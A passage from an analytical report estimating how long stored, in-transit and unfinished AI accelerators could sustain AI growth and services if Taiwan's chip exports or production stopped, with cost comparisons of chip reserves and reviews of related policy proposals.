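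Without new deliveries, even the larger of these stocks would have run out by about October, before the helium shortage ended. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported on 6 November that about 30% of the world's supply was still cut off. The stocks had covered the time it took to find other suppliers. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

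There was enough American helium partly because suppliers had stored so much. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* cites an estimate by Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's that underground caverns held more than the chip industry uses in a year. He also thought chipmakers could outbid nearly all other users. TrendForce puts helium at less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer, so even doubling the price of helium would barely raise the price of a chip.

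Natural gas was the other worry, because it generates 30 to 40% of Taiwan's electricity. In June the state energy company CPC expected Qatari gas to reach Taiwan from early September (Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026). Tankers began to reappear outside the strait that month. By November Qatar was loading about half as many cargoes as before the war (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026).

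Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* that Taiwan's energy supply nevertheless remained stable in July. The shock instead raised energy prices. The state power company Taipower expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024. If it paid the same share of the increase, its bill would rise by about $300 million, or 0.6% of its revenue in the third quarter alone.

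AI chip output does not seem to have fallen. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption at the end of July, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, then rose by 22% in the third quarter, and its inventory fell by five days because it was shipping more wafers, according to 张. TSMC might have produced slightly more without the war, but its customers blamed the shortage on full factories and packaging lines, and nobody seems to have blamed helium.

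Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) had predicted this in April, rating the risk to Asian chip factories as low even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Epoch AI argued that TSMC's electricity cost less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production, and that governments would probably ration other customers first. With less confidence, it expected AI chipmakers to outbid other users for helium. Both parts of the forecast held up for at least eight months, through a longer disruption than many people expected in April. Epoch AI had assumed that the war would not escalate dramatically or spread to other regions, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about the effects of a war over Taiwan.

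### Hoarding

Companies can build a stockpile only if they have warning and somebody has chips to sell. Huawei had both. It had seen the United States impose similar sanctions on the Chinese company ZTE in 2018, and it then had the 120 days to stockpile. News of the HBM controls leaked months before they took effect, and Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders from the main Western accelerator designers.

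A developer trying to hoard AI chips in late 2026 would find few spare ones. With TSMC's packaging lines full, a company that bought extra accelerators would mostly be taking them from another buyer. The world's total stock would hardly change, though more chips might sit unused in storage. For the same reason, proposed government reserves would work better if officials bought the chips during a glut. investingLive (2022) reports that US officials found no evidence of hoarding in the 2021 shortage, when chip factories were also nearly full.

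Governments may also hoard supplies during a shortage. On 10 July 2026, China temporarily banned helium exports. In *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, Hsiao (2026) read the ban as a sign that China did not expect the shortage to ease soon. Japan Helium, a private company, sent part of its overseas supply back to the domestic market. After a cutoff in Taiwan, countries with server factories or warehouses might likewise keep finished accelerators, so chips that had already left Taiwan might not reach the developers that paid for them.

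### Rationing and mismatched parts

When stocks ran low, companies gave priority to their most valuable products. Toyota shifted production to models in high demand. During the Gulf war, Bloomberg analyst Michael Deng expected that a helium shortage could lead chipmakers to favour AI chips over less profitable ones. Contracts also gave some customers priority before the shortage began. Harman had to keep Toyota supplied for four months or more while its own stocks were running short. AI developers with firm contracts would have a similar advantage over those that rent chips at short notice.

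Rationing makes a stock last longer but reduces output. A cloud company with three months of chips can make them last nine months by installing them at a third of the usual rate, but it ends up with the same capacity as if it had installed them all in the first three months.

Missing parts can hold up production even at a company with a large reserve. Huawei needed every other component of the Mate 40 to use its 10 million processors, and it needed foreign memory to use its Ascend dies. After an export stop, Nvidia would have the opposite problem, with plenty of memory on order but few dies or packaging lines to use it. Huawei's experience suggests looking first at the part that has no other source, which for American designers is CoWoS packaging.

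### Losing most of the supply at once

None of these cases involved the loss of most of the world's supply. That matters most for the helium example, where chipmakers coped by outbidding other users. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium and 70% of the supply remained, so they could have had all they needed if other users had cut back by 40%, and the helium stored in the caverns made even that cut unnecessary.

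The same approach would fail for advanced chips. AI accelerators use about 20% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, or about 18% of the world's if TSMC has 90% of the capacity. Only about 13% of leading-edge capacity is outside Taiwan. Even if makers of phones and ordinary computers gave up every wafer, the remaining factories could not fully replace the lost AI chips, and there would be almost nowhere to package the chips they did make. Huawei, too, depended on a working world market after its cutoff. TSMC made the dies for its AI chips, and Samsung made most of the memory.

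AI chip supply is also growing much faster than car production. Toyota builds about 9 million vehicles each year, so a four-month reserve of chips remains a four-month reserve if nobody uses it. Shipments of AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5 times a year, so a year later, a reserve worth six months of shipments would be worth only 2.4 months. A company would have to more than double its reserve every year to keep the same cover, while the oldest chips in it went out of date.

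These cases are too pessimistic about an AI chip cutoff in one respect. Huawei and Toyota needed new chips for every phone or car they sold, so their sales fell once chips ran short. But the phones and base stations that Huawei's customers already owned kept working after September 2020. An AI company that stopped receiving accelerators would be more like the mobile operators that owned those base stations.

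## Scenario models and a combined estimate

No published model of a war over Taiwan seems to give a full estimate of the buffer. The closest attempts either leave out stored and unfinished chips or measure something else, such as company revenue. Combining the chip counts, company accounts and production times gives a rough estimate for early December 2026. Growth could probably stay on trend for about a month and a half if exports stopped, or about six months if production stopped. Today's services could continue for years in either case.

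### A simulated invasion in November 2026

An informal simulation posted online in 2025 comes closest to addressing this question. It starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress in which two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race each other. In May 2025 OpenBrain can perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations a month and DeepCent 7.2 × 10²⁵. OpenBrain's capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, because the world makes 2.25 times as much computing power each year and AI's share of it grows 1.5-fold. DeepCent's capacity grows fivefold a year.

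In one scenario, China invades Taiwan in November 2026, which leaves each country with only the chips it makes at home. America's share of the former world supply drops from 90% to between 5 and 7.5%, so it gets new chips 12 to 18 times more slowly. The American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computers, which multiplies its capacity by 2.5. Two months later, DeepCent steals OpenBrain's work. A program adds up each company's computing month by month, and according to the write-up, both companies reach 3 × 10²⁹ operations after 41 months.

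Working through the program with the 18-fold slowdown gives 40 months for DeepCent and 42 for OpenBrain, so the figure of 41 months is about right. The write-up's date of December is wrong, because 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028. The published code also has a lower target of 10²⁹ operations, which OpenBrain would reach after 25 months. More seriously, the invasion slows only OpenBrain in the code, while DeepCent keeps growing fivefold a year, even though both countries lose Taiwan's chips in the text.

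The simulation includes installed chips and assumes they never fail, but it leaves out stored and unfinished chips. OpenBrain's deliveries drop to a fraction of their previous level in the month of the invasion. They then grow 3.4-fold a year and, leaving aside the merger, reach 63% of their pre-invasion level after two years. This recovery is much faster than the three to five years that full replacement would probably take. The simulation therefore understates chip supply in the first few months and overstates it over the next few years.

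If a small buffer kept OpenBrain's deliveries on trend for three months after the invasion, OpenBrain would reach the higher target after 38 months. That is four months sooner than without the buffer, and would put it ahead of DeepCent.

The starting figures also look low. By November 2026, OpenBrain performs about 4 × 10²⁷ operations a month. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed performs 5.2 × 10²¹ operations a month, so OpenBrain would need about 0.8 million H100s at full speed, or 1.9 million at 40% of it. OpenAI probably has the equivalent of around 7 million H100s. The merger might also add more computing than the simulation assumes. According to Epoch AI, the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

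### Other studies of losing Taiwan

A later online essay on war and AI timelines has no model of its own and describes its comments as mostly speculation. It mainly argues that AI forecasts tend to ignore the possibility of a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. It cites betting odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. It also repeats two very different estimates of the damage. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

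Neither figure is an estimate of how long AI developers would go without chips. Twenty months is too short for full replacement, since even one new factory usually takes longer to build. The 15-year estimate dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factory opened. It also covers all chips, whereas governments could prioritize AI chips. The essay does not mention stored or unfinished chips.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures how concentrated each production step is by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. HBM scores 4,174, and advanced packaging scores 8,100, the square of TSMC's 90% share. The index helps identify which step would be hardest to replace, but it doesn't account for stocks or production times.

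*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) uses a machine-learning model covering 116 chip companies and their suppliers to forecast changes in revenue, inventory and profitability one and two quarters ahead. Its error for revenue one quarter ahead was 23.6% lower than the best competing method's. But these financial results don't show how many accelerators a company has or where they are. The model also had no past loss of Taiwan's chip supply to learn from.

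Policy papers mostly describe the direction of the effect without estimating its size. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would end the West's access to new AI chips and hurt its AI industry much more than China's. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage. Neither estimates how long existing chips would last.

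### Adding up the buffer

The following totals are an original calculation, and no outside source has checked them. They start from four stocks:

- Designers have delivered 5 to 10 million H100e that are not yet running, based on Epoch AI's chip counts and its estimates of installation delays.
- Designers and their partners hold finished chips worth two to five weeks of shipments, or 1.8 to 4.6 million H100e. NVIDIA's accounts are the main evidence.
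- Another 5.5 to 9.2 million are in packaging or final test, based on Epoch AI's production times.
- Unpackaged dies and wafers account for 13 to 20 million more, based on TSMC's inventory and Epoch AI's times. The high case adds a die bank of three weeks' supply.

Nvidia's work in process and the accelerators at server makers are already in these totals, and stored HBM adds nothing without dies.

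The estimate also excludes purchase commitments. NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) reports $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments in July, of which only $92 billion was for the period to January 2027.

An export stop removes everything still in production in Taiwan. Wafers in Arizona also count as zero, for lack of packaging outside Taiwan.

The share of finished chips that an export stop would trap is a guess. The middle case assumes that Taiwanese server factories hold a quarter of the delivered chips that are not yet running, and that half of the designers' finished goods are also in Taiwan. In the low case, Taiwan holds half of those chips and all of the finished goods. In the high case, it holds a tenth of the chips and a quarter of the finished goods.

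The table gives the stocks in millions of H100e. The last two rows give the totals in months of shipments, first at the current rate of about 4 million H100e a month and then with that rate growing 2.5-fold a year.

| | Export stop: low | Middle | High | Production stop: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, not yet running | 2.5 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Finished, not yet sold | 0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
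| In packaging or final test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Unpackaged dies and wafers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Total | 2.5 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Months at constant shipments | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Months of trend growth | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 8.3 |

For the middle case of a production stop, 31.5 million divided by 4 million gives 7.9 months. The growth formula, with a monthly rate of 0.0764, then gives ln(1 + 0.0764 × 7.9) / 0.0764, or 6.2 months.

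The last row slightly understates how long the number of running chips could stay on trend. Data centres are now installing chips that designers shipped weeks or months ago, when shipments were smaller. Using that lower rate raises the middle cases to 1.9 months for an export stop and 7.0 months for a production stop.

The low case combines several unfavourable inputs and the high case several favourable ones, so the true figures are more likely to be near the middle. They could still fall below the low case, because other countries might keep chips that had already left Taiwan, and in a production stop a shortage of gas or chemicals could ruin wafers that TSMC had already started.

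### Services, training and growth

Staying on trend takes a steady flow of new chips, but today's services and training can continue as long as the existing chips keep working. The table below therefore combines the buffer with three assumptions about how long chips last. In the low case, every chip stops working after exactly three years, and in the high case, after exactly six. In the middle case, chips retire at a steady rate between those ages.

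| What the chips must support | Cutoff | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth | Export stop | 3 weeks | 1.6 months | 2.8 months |
| Trend growth | Production stop | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Training and services at today's scale | Export stop | 8 months | 2 years | 4½ years |
| Training and services at today's scale | Production stop | 2¼ years | 3¾ years | 6 years |
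| Today's services only | Export stop | 2¼ years | 3¾ years | 5½ years |
| Today's services only | Production stop | 3 years | 4¾ years | Over 6 years |

The rows for training and services give the time until working capacity falls below what is running now. The last two rows assume that services need half of today's running capacity and that developers give up all training once they have to. All four rows assume that use stays at today's level and leave out software improvements, which would probably extend the times considerably.

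The eight months in the low case are less serious than they seem, because working capacity after a year would still be 94% of today's, and ordinary software improvements could easily make up the difference. In addition, the limit on training applies to total training and research, so developers could still repeat a single run of today's size long after that total had begun to fall.

The service estimates of two to six years are consistent with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty whose explanatory notes give the life of AI chips as "typically only a few years". They also overlap with the three to five years it might take to replace Taiwan's output. With average luck, services could therefore continue at today's level until new factories were producing in volume.

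However, customers would not keep their use at today's level by choice. If use kept growing on trend, serving them could take up the chips used for training within months. Holding use constant would require higher prices or strict limits from the first weeks of the cutoff.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. It shows months of trend growth.

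| Input | Range tried | Export stop | Production stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | None | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Delivered chips not yet running | 5 to 10 million H100e | 1.2 to 2.1 | 5.8 to 6.6 |
| Share of those chips in Taiwan | 50% to 10% | 1.2 to 1.9 | No effect |
| Finished chips within reach after an export stop | 0 to 3.5 million H100e | 1.3 to 2.1 | No effect |
| All finished chips not yet sold | 1.8 to 4.6 million H100e | No effect | 6.0 to 6.4 |
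| Chips still in production | 18 to 29 million H100e | No effect | 5.7 to 7.4 |
| Yearly growth in shipments | 3.3-fold to 1.7-fold | 1.6 to 1.7 | 5.8 to 6.8 |

The kind of cutoff matters more than any of these inputs. For an export stop, the largest uncertainties are how many finished chips exist and where they are. A few server makers could resolve much of that uncertainty by publishing how many accelerators they hold in each country. For a production stop, how long TSMC takes to make a wafer matters most.

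An error in the estimate of monthly shipments hardly changes the months of cover, because the estimates of waiting, finished and unfinished chips all come from multiplying shipments by a length of time. If designers actually ship 3 million H100e a month, each stock is also about a quarter smaller.

The lowest growth rate in the table comes from EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). If Nvidia's revenue grows by 70% and each dollar buys the same amount of computing, capacity would grow 1.7-fold. For capacity to grow 2.5-fold, each dollar would have to buy 47% more computing. Newer chips usually offer more computing per dollar, so 1.7 is probably too low.

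### What a month of chips costs

NVIDIA had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $36 billion a month. If it supplies 65% of the 4 million H100e the world gets each month, its 2.6 million bring in nearly $14,000 each. At that price, a month of world supply would cost about $55 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Google and Amazon get their own chips more cheaply.

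Nvidia itself could stockpile a month's worth of its products for about $9 billion, roughly what they cost to make, but it would give up or postpone $36 billion of sales.

A reserve would also need large additions every year, because growth in shipments would cut one month of cover to 0.4 months. If Nvidia's revenue grew by 70%, a month of its chips would cost about $61 billion. Replacing the missing 60% would cost about $37 billion, as much as the buyer spent in the first year.

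### Proposals for chip reserves

Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied chip stockpiles as part of a larger project on Taiwan. Christopher Ford's *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* (2023) starts from the International Energy Agency's rule that members must store oil equal to 90 days of net imports. Applying the same rule to AI chips would cost about $108 billion for Nvidia's products and up to $165 billion for all designers' products.

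Christopher Ford does not recommend this. He argues that the most advanced chips are expensive to store and lose value quickly, so a country would enter a conflict with last year's technology at best. He also points out that chips are far less uniform than oil. Texas Instruments alone makes up to 18,000 types, and the industry has 200,000 to 300,000 product lines in production at any time.

The argument about variety is weak for AI accelerators, since a few chip models from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provide most of the world's AI computing. The argument about lost value is stronger, but a shortage can slow that loss, as it did for the H100. A stored H100 would have kept its value until 2026, though its owner would have missed three years of use.

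Christopher Ford suggests giving companies a 25% tax credit on chip stocks above 45 days' supply, aimed at firms that build chips into other products, such as cars, aircraft and electronics. A carmaker can store a cheap chip for a year at little cost, so the credit could meaningfully increase stocks there. For AI accelerators, the effect would depend on what counts as stock. Nvidia has about 27 days of finished goods, which is below the threshold, but about 124 days of total inventory. If unfinished chips qualified, the government could end up subsidizing stock in Taiwan that an export stop would trap.

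He also describes a "smart" buffer, in which a private operator would buy and sell common chips for the government and release them to defence and critical infrastructure in a crisis. He suggests an inventory worth a few hundred million dollars. For AI chips, $300 million would buy about six hours of Nvidia's data-centre output, or roughly 22,000 H100e. That might support a few essential government systems but would not noticeably help the AI industry. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* says only that such a stockpile "deserves further study".

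Another proposal concerns much simpler chips. In *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Newkirk (2025) calls for a strategic microelectronics reserve of inexpensive parts such as microcontrollers and power chips. Many of these parts do the same job but don't fit the same circuit boards, so companies would first agree on standard designs. The government would then promise to buy parts built to those designs every year for five years or more. Memory and programmable processors might follow.

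This reserve would not contain accelerators, so it would add nothing to the totals above, but it could help existing accelerators last longer. A server can fail because of a broken power part even when its AI chips still work, and stocking such parts would cost far less than stocking accelerators. The spare parts would extend how long services could continue, though they would not help growth.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (2025) proposes a similar stockpile of programmable chips for military and commercial use, to provide "bridge capacity" during a disruption. The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* compares a chip stockpile to America's oil reserve and argues that it can stabilise both markets and geopolitics. Neither proposal is designed for AI data centres.

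### Whether storing accelerators is worth it

Like hoarding, a reserve bought in a shortage mostly takes chips out of use. Suppose 42.6 million H100e would otherwise be running when a cutoff begins. If governments had already put 4 million of them into storage, only 38.6 million would be running. Installing the reserve after the cutoff would look like a month of growth, but it would only bring capacity back to 42.6 million, and the 4 million would have sat unused until then.

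The reserve could still be worthwhile to its owner, depending on how much guaranteed access to computing is worth. A government might want that access in a war, and spare chips could replace failed ones.

The main cost of a reserve is the value of the work its chips could have done. One month of Nvidia's output equals about 1 million B300s. They would rent for about $32 billion a year at $3.50 per chip per hour, the typical rate for three-year contracts in August 2025. Some of that rent covers electricity and buildings, which stored chips don't need. If half is for the chips themselves, leaving them idle costs $16 billion a year, or 44% of their purchase price. The owner may recover some of that use later if chips wear out with use rather than just becoming outdated.

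*Superintelligence Strategy* reports that many analysts see a "double-digit probability" of an invasion within a decade. The table converts two such probabilities and the higher betting odds above into yearly chances. For each, it shows how many times their normal price the stored chips must be worth during a cutoff for the reserve to break even.

| Chance of an invasion | Chance per year | Break-even value, as a multiple of the normal price |
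|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1% | About 42 |
| 30% in ten years | 3.5% | About 13 |
| 37% in about four years | 11% | About 4 |

A fourfold rise in value is plausible, since Google agreed to pay SpaceX roughly three times the usual rent for GPUs in October 2026 without any cutoff, but a 42-fold rise is much less so. Rents like Google's also make it more expensive to leave chips idle now, and at $11.50 an hour the break-even multiples would be more than three times as high. A large reserve of finished accelerators therefore looks like a poor purchase in late 2026 unless the buyer thinks war is quite likely.

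Private companies have even less reason to pay. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that it is hard to get companies to buy insurance against geopolitical events that may never happen. According to the article, they will support Samsung or Intel as alternatives to TSMC only when they realise how much revenue the present shortage is costing them. A second manufacturer would take years to develop, but unlike a reserve, it would also add chips in normal times.

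Long-term purchase commitments might also increase production. Chipmakers are reluctant to expand partly because they have built too much capacity before, according to CNAS (2026). A government that promised to buy chips for five years, as Newkirk proposes for simpler chips, would take on some of the risk of overbuilding. But factories take years to build, so a promise made now would add few chips before 2029.

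### Cheaper ways to lengthen the cover

Moving finished chips out of Taiwan sooner would extend the cover without leaving more chips idle. In the middle case, an export stop traps 3.3 million H100e of finished chips. If all of them had already left the island, the cover would rise from 1.6 months to 2.4. Companies could fly accelerators out as soon as they pass their final test and assemble more of the servers elsewhere. They wouldn't have to buy more chips, but server factories outside Taiwan would need capacity for the extra work.

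A die bank abroad could be another option. Packaging now limits accelerator output more than wafer supply does, so making extra dies would take few accelerators off the market, provided TSMC could make them on lines with spare capacity. The dies for one month of world output, or 1.6 million B300s, would cost only about $1.5 billion, and the matching memory would cost about $5.6 billion more.

In an export stop, these dies still couldn't be used until a packaging plant outside Taiwan was ready. If Amkor's Arizona plant could package 150,000 B300s a month, it would need nearly 11 months to package one month's worth of dies. Most of a much larger bank would sit unused while newer designs replaced it. So a die bank could help the first packaging plant start quickly, but it couldn't keep growth on trend.

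Governments could also plan how to share the chips already installed. Ford recommends setting priorities before a crisis, with defence first and critical civilian systems next. One percent of the AI computing now running is more than 400,000 H100e, which would cost about $6 billion to buy and store. A contract giving the government first use of that capacity in an emergency would probably cost much less, and the chips could do other work until then.
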